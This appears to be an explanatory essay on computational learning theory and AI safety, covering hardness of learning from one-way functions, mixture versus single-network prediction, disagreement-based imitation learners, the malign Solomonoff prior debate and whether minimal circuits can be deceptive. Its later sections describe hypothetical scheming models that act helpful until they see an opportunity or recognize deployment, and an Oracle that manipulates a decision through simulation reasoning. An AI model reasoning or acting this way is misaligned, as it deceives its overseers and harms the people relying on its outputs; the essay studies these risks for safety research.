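Repeating this would reveal which kind of function it was, so the learner can't exist if the pseudorandom function is secure. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) uses a similar test. The learned rule has an expected error of at most 10 percent on pseudorandom data, compared with 50 percent on random data, so a cutoff at 20 percent separates the two. Letting the learner choose its own inputs doesn't help, because a pseudorandom function must look random on chosen inputs too.

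### One-way functions and universal prediction

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody has published a fast way to recover the primes on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function, and a pseudorandom function from any such generator.

Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin connected one-way functions to prediction in 1990. By their theorem, as *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) explains, universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when one-way functions exist. Universal extrapolation means predicting how the output of an unknown, randomly chosen program will continue, when the program runs within a time limit. If one-way functions exist, pseudorandom streams defeat any such predictor. The other half of the theorem turns prediction into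 a problem of reversing a function:

1. Take the function that reads a random program, runs it for a fixed number of steps and returns the beginning of its output. It is easy to compute.
2. If there are no one-way functions, a fast algorithm can reverse it. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed that such an algorithm can even choose almost evenly among all the programs that produce the observed beginning.
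3. Run the chosen program further and use its next output as the prediction.

Choosing a program at random favors short programs, because each has many padded copies, so the result is a sample from the predictions of a time-limited Solomonoff mixture. If secure cryptography exists, no fast, general approximation of that mixture can exist.

The same limit applies even to measuring simplicity. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that one-way functions exist if and only if the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit is hard to compute for a noticeable share of random strings.

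Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima studied what a predictor could do if these problems were easy. In Goldberg and colleagues' version, an efficient way to estimate time-limited program length would allow efficient prediction of every source with a short, fast program. The predictor divides the past into blocks because conditioning on all of it at once could take exponentially long. It conditions only on the current block and keeps the earlier ones as stored data that programs can read.

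Even then, the known guarantee for the efficient predictor requires far more data than Solomonoff's method. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates a stream of bits, and we want predictions within 0.1 of the true probabilities at 90 percent of positions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Solomonoff's method needs about a million observations, while the guarantee for the efficient predictor requires about 10^14.

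If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can predict every efficiently generated source, even if it is allowed a constant error rate. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) extends this limit to quantum learners under a related assumption.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. Particular candidates can fail. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a much faster quantum attack on some structured lattice problems, but according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, it found no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems. The general theorems require only that at least one one-way function exists, and they don't identify which.

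### What a time-limited observer can learn

Kolmogorov complexity assigns the cipher stream about 5,128 bits of information, while a feasible learner finds nothing in it but noise. Finzi and colleagues propose measures that depend on the observer's computing time. Consider all programs P that assign probabilities to data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

length of P + expected log loss of P on X

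The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with that time limit can use. The program's expected loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that the observer has to treat as random.

Finzi and colleagues prove that n bits from a pseudorandom generator with a random seed have time-bounded entropy above n − 2 − nε and epiplexity of at most c + nε. Here c is a constant and ε is the small advantage a fast test might have over guessing. A million-bit cipher stream therefore has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, although its ordinary entropy is only the 128 bits of the key.

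This result depends on choosing P before anyone draws the key. If we fix the key first, the best program contains it and predicts the stream perfectly, though no feasible learner could find that program. The definition limits how long a model may run but not how long the search for it may take. Finzi and colleagues mention a variant that would count only the models a particular training procedure can reach, which would be closer to what we want to know about trained networks.

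In practice, epiplexity is estimated from a network's training loss. A simple version adds up the difference between the loss on each training token and the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a billion tokens, the estimate is a billion bits. On the cipher stream the loss stays flat, so the estimate is close to zero.

A short program can also produce data that a learner with limited computing time needs a much longer model to predict well. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules update a grid of cells, and recognizable objects appear that move and collide. An observer with enough computing time can predict the grid by running the rules, but one with less can do better by learning the kinds of objects and how they behave, which may take a much longer description than the rules.

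Fortnow proves what happens when an efficient model fits pseudorandom data as well as possible. Let D be the distribution of a generator's n-bit outputs and U the uniform distribution. D is far from uniform: the average excess loss from predicting its strings as coin flips is n minus the length of the key, or 999,872 bits in the million-bit example. But if an efficient model μ does at least as well on D as coin flipping does, μ must itself be almost uniform. The proof compares the model's extra loss on the two distributions:

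1. Let f(x) be the loss of μ on x minus n, the loss of coin flipping. A fast algorithm can compute it.
2. By assumption, the average of f over D is zero or less.
3. Since D is pseudorandom, the average of f over U must be almost the same. Otherwise f would provide a test to tell D from U.
4. The average of f over U measures how far μ is from uniform, and it can't be negative. It must therefore be close to zero.

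(The proof also requires that μ never give any string too small a probability, which holds for ordinary language models.) In a post about the result, *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), Fortnow compares this to how people treat a coin flip as random because the physics is too complicated to work out.

### Data that nobody encrypted

Ordinary training data are mostly not encrypted, so these results may have limited relevance to ordinary networks. Goldberg and colleagues similarly point out that the hardness results concern unrestricted circuits, and that deployed learning methods are not guaranteed to learn all of these. They add that more restricted tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. The success of deep learning is therefore consistent with the theorems, which don't imply that it will fail on text or images.

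*Deep learning as program synthesis* argues that learning works because consistent, discoverable rules govern the world, which suggests why natural data are easier to learn than the cipher stream. The cipher stream also follows a fixed rule, so consistency isn't enough. The objection depends on the rules being discoverable, which has to be settled separately for each kind of data.

Some natural data fail this condition. Finzi and colleagues give the example of configuration files, which contain hashes and randomly generated access keys. A language model can learn where a hash belongs and how long it should be, but it will usually have to guess the characters. They also expect less extreme gaps to matter in machine learning, such as the gap between computations that take quadratic time and those whose time grows with a higher power of the input length. A rule could be learnable in principle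 but require more compute than a particular training run provides.

Ebtekar and colleagues present Solomonoff induction as the ideal for prediction in the limit of infinite computation. The cipher stream is consistent with that claim, but it shows that more computation may not bring a learner closer to the ideal. A learner with a thousand times more computation would have almost the same loss on the stream, because it could still try only a tiny fraction of the 2^128 keys.

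The objection is stronger against applying these results to goals. Nobody has shown that a helpful goal or a deceptive one is hidden in training data the way a key is hidden in a cipher stream, so cryptography gives no reason to expect either. But if one-way functions exist, cryptography does rule out a general law that efficient training finds the shortest program that fits the data. On the cipher stream, the difference in loss between the Solomonoff mixture and a feasible learner grows by almost one bit with each additional bit of data, and we can make it as large as we like by using longer keys.

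## Predicting with a mixture and predicting with one network

However much data it receives, Solomonoff induction averages the predictions of every program that still fits. A deployed neural network uses one setting of its trained weights, so all its predictions come from a single hypothesis, called a point hypothesis.

Suppose that three hypotheses about a series of bits remain, with these posterior weights:

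| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A is the most probable hypothesis, and a learner that uses A alone predicts a 1. The mixture gives 1 a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.45, so it gives 0 the higher probability. If the bit is 0, the log loss is 2.3 bits for A and 0.9 bits for the mixture. Bayes' rule then lowers the weight of A to 0.18 and raises that of B to 0.49, so a learner that always uses the most probable hypothesis switches to B.

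### What each method guarantees

In *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, Poland and Hutter compared the mixture with a learner that uses only the hypothesis with the shortest total description of itself and the data. If prior weights are 2^(−length), this is the most probable hypothesis given the data. They regard training a network with a penalty against overfitting as approximating this method.

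At each step they take the difference between the predicted and the true probability of every possible symbol, square these differences and add them up. The total error is the sum over all steps, averaged over the data that the true source might produce. (The log loss would be less useful here, because a single hypothesis can be certain and wrong, which makes its loss infinite.) If the true source is among the hypotheses and has prior weight w, then

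- the total error of the mixture is at most ln(1/w);
- the total error of the best single hypothesis is at most a constant times 1/w.

With w = 2^(−K), the first bound is about 0.69K and the second grows as 2^K. For a source with a 20-bit description, the first is about 14 and the second is on the order of a million.

An example adapted from theirs illustrates the difference. The data are all 1s, and there are 1,024 hypotheses. One is "always 1". The others predict 1s before a certain step and 0s from then on, and each switches at a different step from 1 to 1,023. All have weights of about 2^(−10), but those that switch earlier have slightly more, and "always 1" has the least.

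1. At step 1, the most probable hypothesis is the one that switches immediately. It predicts 0 and is wrong.
2. At step 2, the most probable remaining hypothesis is the one that switches at step 2, so the learner is wrong again.
3. This continues until the learner has made 1,023 wrong predictions in a row, for a total error of 2,046.
4. The mixture gives 0 a probability of only about 1/1,024 at step 1, because a single hypothesis predicts it. This probability rises slowly as hypotheses drop out, and it reaches one half only at step 1,023. The total error is about 1.3.

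Each false hypothesis predicts correctly until its own switch, so at almost every step the mixture puts nearly all its weight on the correct prediction. The learner that uses one hypothesis at a time does not use this agreement among the hypotheses.

The gap can be exponential even when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed probability of heads. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2004) considers a fair coin and 2^N − 1 alternatives whose probabilities of heads are 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, all weighted equally. The total error of the best single hypothesis is at least (2^N − 5)/84, or about 12,500 for N = 20. These errors are spread over an enormous number of flips, and after n flips the expected error at the next one is never much more than N/n. Under mild conditions on the prior, the total falls to about the mixture's level. For models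 with continuous parameters, such as networks, the total error has no fixed limit but grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and under suitable assumptions the two methods do about equally well.

So the exponential bound is probably of little use for predicting a network's errors on ordinary data, because such data resemble repeated coin flips more than a sequence with a hidden switch. The bound is more relevant to scheming, since a schemer behaves like a helpful model until it sees an opportunity, just as the false hypotheses in the first example match the truth until they switch. The learner in that example at least drops a hypothesis after one error, whereas a deployed network keeps its weights until engineers retrain or replace it.

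### Using disagreement as a safeguard

In a mixture, a hypothesis with bad aims (perhaps even one containing an agent that predicts well to gain influence) has only a share of the weight. If an accurate hypothesis also has some weight, the two will disagree when the bad one starts to deviate. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that uses such disagreements. It has to act as a human demonstrator would, and it can ask the demonstrator to take over at any step:

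1. Keep a posterior over many models of the demonstrator, and rank them by weight.
2. Take a model seriously if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the programmer chooses.
3. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose, and update the posterior on the choice.

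Suppose A, B and C are models of a demonstrator who chooses between actions 1 and 0, and α is 0.1. All three models count as serious. The lowest probability any of them gives is 0.1 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 0, so the learner asks for help 70 percent of the time. If a treacherous model predicts a harmful action that the true model gives a probability of zero, the learner never takes that action on its own, however much weight the treacherous model has. The demonstrator's answer then counts against the treacherous model.

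This protection requires the true model to remain among the serious ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, it never stops being one of them, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a hundred million, that probability is at least 99 percent. They also prove that the learner asks questions less often over time, and that events that are very unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the learner acts.

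In a simulated travel agency, the learner had to imitate an employee who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. It started with 531,441 possible models of the employee. About three eighths of the 32,768 steps required a recommendation, and the learner asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

The general guarantee is much weaker than this result. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and for two actions and the values of w and α above, the limit is about 5 × 10^31. Since α must be smaller than w, the limit grows at least as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues point out that in this respect their scheme is more like predicting with a single hypothesis than with a mixture. They also acknowledge that the demonstrator's true policy must be among the models, which is often unrealistic, and that they can't offer general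 guidance on estimating w.

### Would an ensemble of networks disagree?

With a single network, there are no other models to compare predictions with, and the network's own probabilities are a poor substitute. If it gives an action a probability of one half, the demonstrator may be choosing at random, or two good explanations of the demonstrator's behavior may make opposite predictions, each with certainty. Cohen and colleagues' learner would act on its own in the first case and ask the demonstrator in the second.

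Critics of applying the scheme to deep learning argued that searching for a network resembles searching for the single most probable hypothesis. They expected efficient learning methods to run one hypothesis most of the time, because running many multiplies the computation needed for every decision. The number of hypotheses the scheme needs depends on how much more prior weight treacherous models have than the accurate one. One critic thought this ratio could well be 2^100 or more, which would make the scheme unusable. Another concern was that many cautious systems might all stop and wait for instructions at once.

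A supporter replied that engineers could approximate the top few hypotheses by training several networks from different random weights, or by adding noise during training. Engineers could also train a second network to make the opposite prediction, then compare the two networks' training times or weight sizes. If the opposite prediction is almost as easy to learn, the data don't determine which prediction is correct.

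The critics doubted that such networks would be diverse enough. Networks trained by the same procedure tend to behave alike, and there is evidence that their differences shrink as they grow larger. The experiment by Mingard and colleagues on even and odd digits fits this view, because most training runs ended in one of a few tens of functions. However, it compared the networks only on ordinary images.

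The value of an ensemble depends heavily on whether the outcomes of its training runs are independent. Suppose training produces a schemer half the time. If ten runs are independent, the chance that all ten networks are schemers is 1 in 1,024, and one honest network is enough to trigger a query. If the outcome instead depends entirely on the data and architecture that the runs share, the chance is still one half, and the other nine networks use more compute without reducing the risk.

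### One network that predicts like a mixture

A network with fixed weights can also average over hypotheses within a single run. Suppose a network is trained on sequences of coin flips, half from a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time and half from one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. The sequences aren't labeled by coin. To get the lowest average log loss, the network has to give heads a probability of 50 percent at first and 82 percent after one head, which are the predictions of a Bayesian mixture over the two coins. The same weights produce both predictions from different contexts.

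In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues applied this idea to programs drawn from their truncated version of the Solomonoff prior. The programs were written in a variant of the language Brainfuck, ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. The network's predictions would converge to those of the truncated prior if the network had unlimited data and could represent and find the best predictor.

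The clearest evidence of mixture prediction came from networks trained on simpler data, in which the probability of each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. An efficient algorithm can compute the exact mixture for such data. A large transformer's predictions overlapped almost completely with the algorithm's on sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers failed, but LSTMs, an older kind of network with a running memory, still did well.

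For random programs, there was no exact answer to compare the networks with. All the networks had a lower loss than a bound calculated from shortened versions of the programs that generated the data, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call this bound loose. Outputs of longer programs were harder to predict, and training on program outputs helped transformers slightly on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. These results are consistent with an approximate Solomonoff mixture, but other predictors could produce them too. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly objects that a low loss does not establish that a language model weights programs by 2^(−length).

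Later work extended the method and its theory. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2026 project by Cowsik and colleagues in which the generator of random programs evolves together with the network. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) connects the approach to data compression and leaves open what happens when training is imperfect.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, took up that question. Suppose a network's expected log loss over a whole sequence is within η bits of the ideal mixture's. Averaged over all sources according to their prior weights, its total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69η. But for a single source with a K-bit description, the excess can be on the order of η × 2^K. Their construction, here with η = 0.001, shows how:

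1. Take a source that always prints the same sequence, and an opening of that sequence that has a probability of 2^(−30) under the mixture.
2. Build a predictor that copies the mixture everywhere except after this opening. There it treats the next million or so bits as coin flips.
3. These predictions add at most a million bits of loss, but only once in 2^30 sequences, or about a billion. The average increase is therefore at most 0.001 bits.
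4. On the chosen source, the opening always occurs. The predictor then makes a million useless predictions, with a total error of about 500,000. The ideal mixture's total error is at most about 21 if the source has a 30-bit description.

A footnote in the conference version of Grau-Moya and colleagues' paper suggested that approximation errors would simply be added to Solomonoff's bound. That is plausible if the error is small at every step of the sequence in question, but training controls only the average error, so it does little to reduce error in contexts that rarely occur. The result also depends on the choice of programming language. If moving to another universal machine changes description lengths by up to 20 bits, the part of the average-case bound that contains η can grow by a factor of 4^20, about a trillion.

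Engineers can reduce the problem for rare sources they know about. If they devote 1 percent of training to one family of sources, the excess error on that family is, up to a constant factor, at most log2(100) + 100η, however rare the family was before. But they need to be able to generate suitable examples, and a schemer may be waiting for a situation they can't imitate convincingly.

These results bear on a proposal by the supporter of ensembles, in the same discussion, to train one network on artificial environments drawn from a resource-limited Solomonoff prior, reward it for accurate predictions, and let it decline to answer when it is unsure. Such a network might learn to notice disagreement among hypotheses without anyone running them separately. A critic objected that nothing guarantees the network would pursue this reward after training, since it might behave well only until it recognized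 the real world. The supporter answered that the network would learn nothing about the real world from artificial data, and that it couldn't recognize deployment if reality were like another draw from the same prior. The critic doubted that a system without real data could be competitive.

The supporter also hoped that a training score close to the theoretical best would be strong evidence of safety. Li and Teng's theorem limits what such a score can establish. The real world surely takes more than 30 bits to describe, so a network's average score could be within a thousandth of a bit of the best possible and the network could still fail in the real world for a million steps. In Cohen and colleagues' scheme, ordinary software outside the models compares them and lets any serious model block an action. When one network does the averaging, the comparison is itself learned and may be least reliable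 in situations that training rarely covered.

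## Whether the malign-prior argument applies to circuits and networks

Comparing several models doesn't protect an imitation learner if treacherous models start with vastly more prior weight than the accurate one. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that they may well do so in the Solomonoff prior. The prior would then be *malign*, meaning that much of its weight belongs to programs containing agents who predict well to gain influence over whoever uses the predictions. Mark Xu restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), and people have disputed it since.

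### The argument about the ideal prior

Suppose someone uses the Solomonoff prior to predict the signal from a camera, and makes important decisions based on the predictions. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An honest program for the signal has to describe the laws of physics, pick out the camera from everything else in the universe, and convert what happens there into bits. Picking out the camera takes many bits.
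2. Much shorter programs can simulate other universes with simple laws. The prior doesn't penalize running time, so these programs can run until intelligent life evolves and spreads.
3. Such a program also needs an output rule, for example to read one cell of the simulated universe at regular intervals.
4. The inhabitants may work out their own physics, realize that their universe is one of the programs in the prior, and guess which output rules are simplest.
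5. They study other possible worlds to find people who use the prior for important decisions. They then put accurate predictions for those people in the places that a simple output rule would read.
6. Their program fits the data and keeps its weight. When a decision comes up that they care about, they change the prediction to suit their own aims.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life. In the most favorable language, the rules take about six bytes, a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square takes eight more, and an output rule takes perhaps two, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He allows for anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes. By contrast, he guesses that it takes at least a megabyte to single out an important decision that someone makes with a particular version of the prior. Programs that predict such data well will be about that long too, which is more than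 enough to specify a universe whose inhabitants care about this decision.

The inhabitants also gain by ignoring anyone whose programming language gives their universe a long description, and anyone whose decisions don't matter to them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion users have a suitable language, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Focusing on those cases gives the inhabitants an advantage of 30 to 40 bits over a program that tries to predict equally well for everyone.

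Xu compares the result to a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write nearly any program in this language is to pass ordinary Python code to the command "exec", which runs it. A safety feature of the new language would have little effect, because most short programs would bypass it. The shortest description of our world might likewise go through a description of another world.

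### Objections and replies

Xu argues that when a program predicts honestly for a while and then cheats, the switch adds nothing to the program's length, because it comes from the agents' own reasoning. If the program itself contained the switch, it would need more code than one that is always honest.

One critic argued that the inhabitants of a universe simulated by a Turing machine couldn't send a deliberate message through the machine's output. The instructions for writing output are separate from those that run the universe, and nothing inside the universe depends on them. A machine with ten internal states that reads three binary tapes can be in 80 situations, and in each it may write 0, write 1 or write nothing. That gives 3^80 possible output rules, about 10^38, and the inhabitants have no way to find out which one applies. If their universe has matched someone's data so far, their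 best way to keep matching it is to carry on as usual.

Christiano replied that a camera isn't easy to read either. No simple output rule prints its pixels, so the honest program needs a long rule as well. Suppose a fraction 2^(−1,000) of all rules reads a given camera, and a fraction 2^(−600) reads the most energetic events in a universe. A civilization that controls those events would have an advantage of 400 bits, even though any particular signal would almost certainly not be read. It could also write to many places at once. This answers the claim that the agents must know their output rule, but Christiano chose the numbers arbitrarily, and the conclusion depends on them. A reviewer of Xu's essay similarly complained that we can't determine from verbal arguments how many universes full of agents there are for each person who uses the prior.

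The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different problem in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024). Agents in a computable universe can't compute the Solomonoff prior or simulate anyone who does, so although they can influence it, they can't work out how to use that influence. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they can't influence the approximation, because a practical method would favor programs that finish quickly, and a program that simulates a universe until life evolves is extremely slow.

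A commenter answered that people often influence processes they couldn't carry out themselves. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will choose whom to trust without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist replied that the agents' approximation of the prior may not be harmless. It contains programs whose own agents use a coarser approximation, and so on, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small. The commenter still thought it reasonable to start by ignoring these errors. It is hard to say who is right without a formal model of the situation.

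In a review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth argued from the theorem about total loss that, with enough data, any program that gives up accuracy for influence loses its weight. He added that the guarantee fails when the predictions affect the world, because a world that contains a Solomonoff predictor isn't computable. Christiano answered that the agents could cheat only on important decisions for which no feedback arrives. The theorem leaves room for this. If the honest program is a megabyte long, the theorem allows the mixture about eight million bits of excess loss, and a single disastrous prediction may add only a few. Christiano nevertheless agreed that the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. It arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its hypotheses, and he thinks we should avoid that situation anyway.

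Cole Wyeth, who had rejected the argument, became more sympathetic to it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that it runs on a computer. Under the prior, its data could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the honest program must use bits to specify a decision maker's sensors. A civilization that simulates only decision makers avoids most of these bits.

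But Wyeth also lists many conditions for the argument to work. The attackers' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify. It needs a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants have to care about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival attackers. The user's universe has to be computable, and the user has to be able to reason about the attackers. Wyeth guesses that the Solomonoff prior probably isn't malign in practice.

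### What the argument needs from a prior

Nobody has refuted the argument as a claim about the ideal prior or made it precise enough to prove. It is harder to apply to a network, because it relies on features of the Solomonoff prior that networks lack. The table compares three learners, including a bounded Bayesian learner like Bushnaq's, which has fixed limits on program length, memory and running time.

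| What the argument needs | Solomonoff prior | Bounded Bayesian learner | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough running time for a universe to produce agents | Yes | No, with any realistic limit | No |
| Much more weight for shorter programs | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Competition among all programs from the start | Yes | Among those within the limits | No |
| Agents who can work out who uses the predictions | Possibly | Only if their reasoning fits the limits | Only if the network itself can reason this well |

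The lack of running time is the most serious problem. One pass through a network with a trillion weights takes about two trillion operations. Updating a trillion-cell Game of Life grid a trillion times takes at least 10^24. Even if the network wrote a million tokens before answering, it would fall short by a factor of 500,000, and simulating the evolution of intelligent life would presumably take far more operations.

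A mild penalty on running time would not exclude such universes. Xu considers the *speed prior*, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that runs for 10^30 steps then incurs a penalty of about 100 bits, which is small compared with a description one megabyte long. A strict time limit excludes the program, but it also excludes any full simulation of our own universe. A commenter on Wyeth's post objected to time-limited induction for this reason, arguing that the remaining hypotheses would no longer describe reality as a scientific theory does. A defender of the method replied that most of science outside particle physics also consists of approximations that need little computation.

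The argument's assumption that the attackers' universe has a short description is also doubtful. Xu's six-byte program for the Game of Life uses a language that happens to suit it, and another solution he mentions takes 96 bytes. In a network, a short program would help the attackers only if it filled a large share of weight space, and Bushnaq considers the conjecture that short programs do so false in general. Instead of a programming language, the attackers would also have to target an architecture and initialization that favored their universe.

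Gradient descent does not compare all possible programs. It would have to build a simulated universe step by step, and half of a simulated universe predicts nothing useful, so there would be no gradient toward the complete simulation. Searching for a cipher key is similar, because a key with one wrong bit decrypts no better than a key with many wrong bits.

### Attackers that a predictor only reasons about

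A capable predictor might be vulnerable to such attackers without simulating them. In another review of Xu's essay, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that the attack could also work on speed priors and neural networks. She thought the system would have to prefer simple explanations, form hypotheses about its own observations instead of the world as a whole, and reason well enough to estimate what other civilizations are likely to want. It could then conclude that it is probably in a simulation, because that would explain why it is the one making such an important decision.

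David Matolcsi goes further in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), where he argues that the Solomonoff prior isn't essential. He imagines asking a superintelligent predictor, an "Oracle", whether humanity's president will in ten years approve of going to war with some aliens or of giving in to their demands:

1. The Oracle expects humanity to win the war, so war would normally be the better choice.
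2. It reasons that simulations of an Oracle at such a moment are cheap, and that there are probably many more of them than real cases.
3. It estimates what the makers of these simulations want and concludes that they probably have more in common with the aliens than with us.
4. It therefore expects them to show it an approving president if it recommends giving in, and a disapproving one if it recommends war.
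5. It recommends giving in. In a real case, humanity then loses its territory for nothing.

Matolcsi thinks the problem lies as much in the question put to the Oracle as in the Oracle itself. A decision in the real world affects far more than the same decision in a small simulation, so we should weigh each possibility by its stakes, which a probability alone doesn't include. He also doubts that any of this will matter in practice in the near or medium term.

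A reader of Kosoy's review objected that human motives don't work this way, because no argument about distant civilizations would persuade most people to harm a relative in front of them. Engineers might also train a system to avoid such reasoning, or to stop and ask when its motives conflict. Kosoy doubted that stopping to ask would work. A system that stops at every small conflict would never act, and any looser threshold could fail if the system considered the simulation hypothesis overwhelmingly more probable than the truth.

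This version of the argument needs much less computation, so it could still apply to a bounded network. However, it concerns how a very capable system reasons after training rather than the network's prior, and the experiments on random initialization and weight decay provide little evidence about that reasoning.

### Can the smallest circuit contain an agent?

Christiano suspected that the trouble with the Solomonoff prior comes from too much computation, and that a learner that selected only for efficiency would avoid it. In *Open question* (2018), he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting a person's behavior to a given accuracy, could contain an agent with its own aims. He expected it couldn't. An agent that predicts well only to serve its aims has to work out whether it should predict well. Suppose this takes 10,000 of a circuit's million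 gates. Replacing those gates with the fixed answer "yes" gives a circuit that can't decide to stop predicting well. The new circuit makes the same predictions with 990,000 gates, so the original wasn't the smallest.

This is hard to turn into a proof, partly because nobody has precisely defined such an agent. The agent's reasoning might also be mixed up with the rest of the computation. In the extreme case, someone could scramble the circuit cryptographically, so that no efficient procedure could find the gates to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof couldn't give an efficient way to build it.

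Hubinger, who worked on the problem with guidance from Christiano, argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit can be deceptive after all. His construction uses circuits that learn while they run:

1. Take a large set of tasks, each of which includes its own training data. One might be to classify an image on the basis of some labeled examples.
2. Assume that the smallest circuit with a given average score on these tasks works by searching for a good model for each task and then running that model.
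3. Assume that on at least one task, this search finds a deceptive model.
4. Combine all the tasks into a single task that begins by choosing one of them at random, with equal probability.
5. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score on the original set. The smallest circuit that reaches the required score is therefore the same one as before.
6. That circuit runs a deceptive model in one of the situations that the combined task can produce. So there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

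The reason for step 2 is that stored answers take more space with every task, while a learning procedure has a fixed size. If each task needs 1,000 gates of stored answers and a learning procedure needs ten million gates, learning takes fewer gates once there are more than 10,000 tasks. The reason for step 3 is that the pressure for efficiency applies to the search procedure and not to what it finds, so the quickest search might look for short programs rather than quick ones. Hubinger believes that short programs are likely to be deceptive when the task is complex enough.

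One commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the assumption that the circuit searches, so it works for any property. If the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, the smallest circuit for the combined task has it too. The converse is trivial, because a set may contain only one task. The proof therefore shows that two open questions are equivalent without answering either. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general than he had stated, but thought the story about search made the assumptions plausible.

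Another commenter doubted that the most efficient circuit would learn anything while it runs. The commenter argued that people use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write the program directly, but that a direct program would be faster if someone could find it. On this view, the most efficient circuit would leave out the search and keep only its result, for the same reason it would leave out an agent's unnecessary reasoning. Hubinger gave the counterexample of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where it seems hard to do better than gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a table of answers would fail on unlimited inputs, but still expected good direct rules to be more efficient.

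The comparison also depends on how long the search takes, because a circuit needs separate gates for every step. If the input has 30 binary digits, a table of answers has about a billion entries. A search through a billion candidates takes at least a billion gates, so it saves little or nothing over the table. Step 2 therefore assumes a search that is much faster than trying every possibility. That assumption is reasonable for some problems, where gradient descent is such a search, but nobody has proved that the smallest circuit for any natural set of tasks uses it.

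Christiano later called the argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question. He then asked whether selecting for small circuits causes the deception, or whether the inner search alone causes it. If selecting for efficiency is safe in itself, engineers might be able to make the inner search safe too. A person who judges a model's forecasts and knows that one kind of search is safer would trust forecasts from that search more, so training on those judgments would encourage the model to use it internally. Christiano thought it quite unclear whether this would work, but he didn't want the counterexample to discourage people from trying.

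### Gradient descent does not look for the smallest circuit

Christiano and Hubinger both asked about the smallest circuit, but ordinary training holds a network's size and running time fixed. A network with 100 layers runs all of them on every input, whether or not it needs them. If a schemer's reasoning uses 0.1 percent of the computation, as in Carlsmith's rough estimate, removing it doesn't make the network faster. Removing it helps only if training can use the freed capacity to reduce the loss, or if weight decay shrinks the weights it used. Christiano's argument about unnecessary gates therefore offers only weak protection against scheming in a real network.

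The same fact weakens Hubinger's construction as a prediction about training. A network with room for direct rules doesn't need to save space by replacing them with a search. One critic of the idea that training favors internal search noted that searching takes computation that the network could use for a better direct policy. A very short sorting program can shuffle a list at random until it happens to be in order, but it is useless if it must finish within a fixed number of steps. The critic allowed for exceptions, such as random mazes, which have few regularities to exploit. The argument also covers only the explicit comparison of many candidates, and a system can pursue a goal without doing that.

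### Models with aims of their own

The claim that civilizations in other short programs would gain influence over a network's predictions is different from the claim that training may produce a network with its own aims. There is very little support for the idea that simulated civilizations could arise inside a trained network, because a network has nowhere near the computation to run them and gradient descent has no way to assemble them. But a network with its own aims needs only enough planning ability to scheme, not a simulated universe, and that ability could fit in a network of realistic size.

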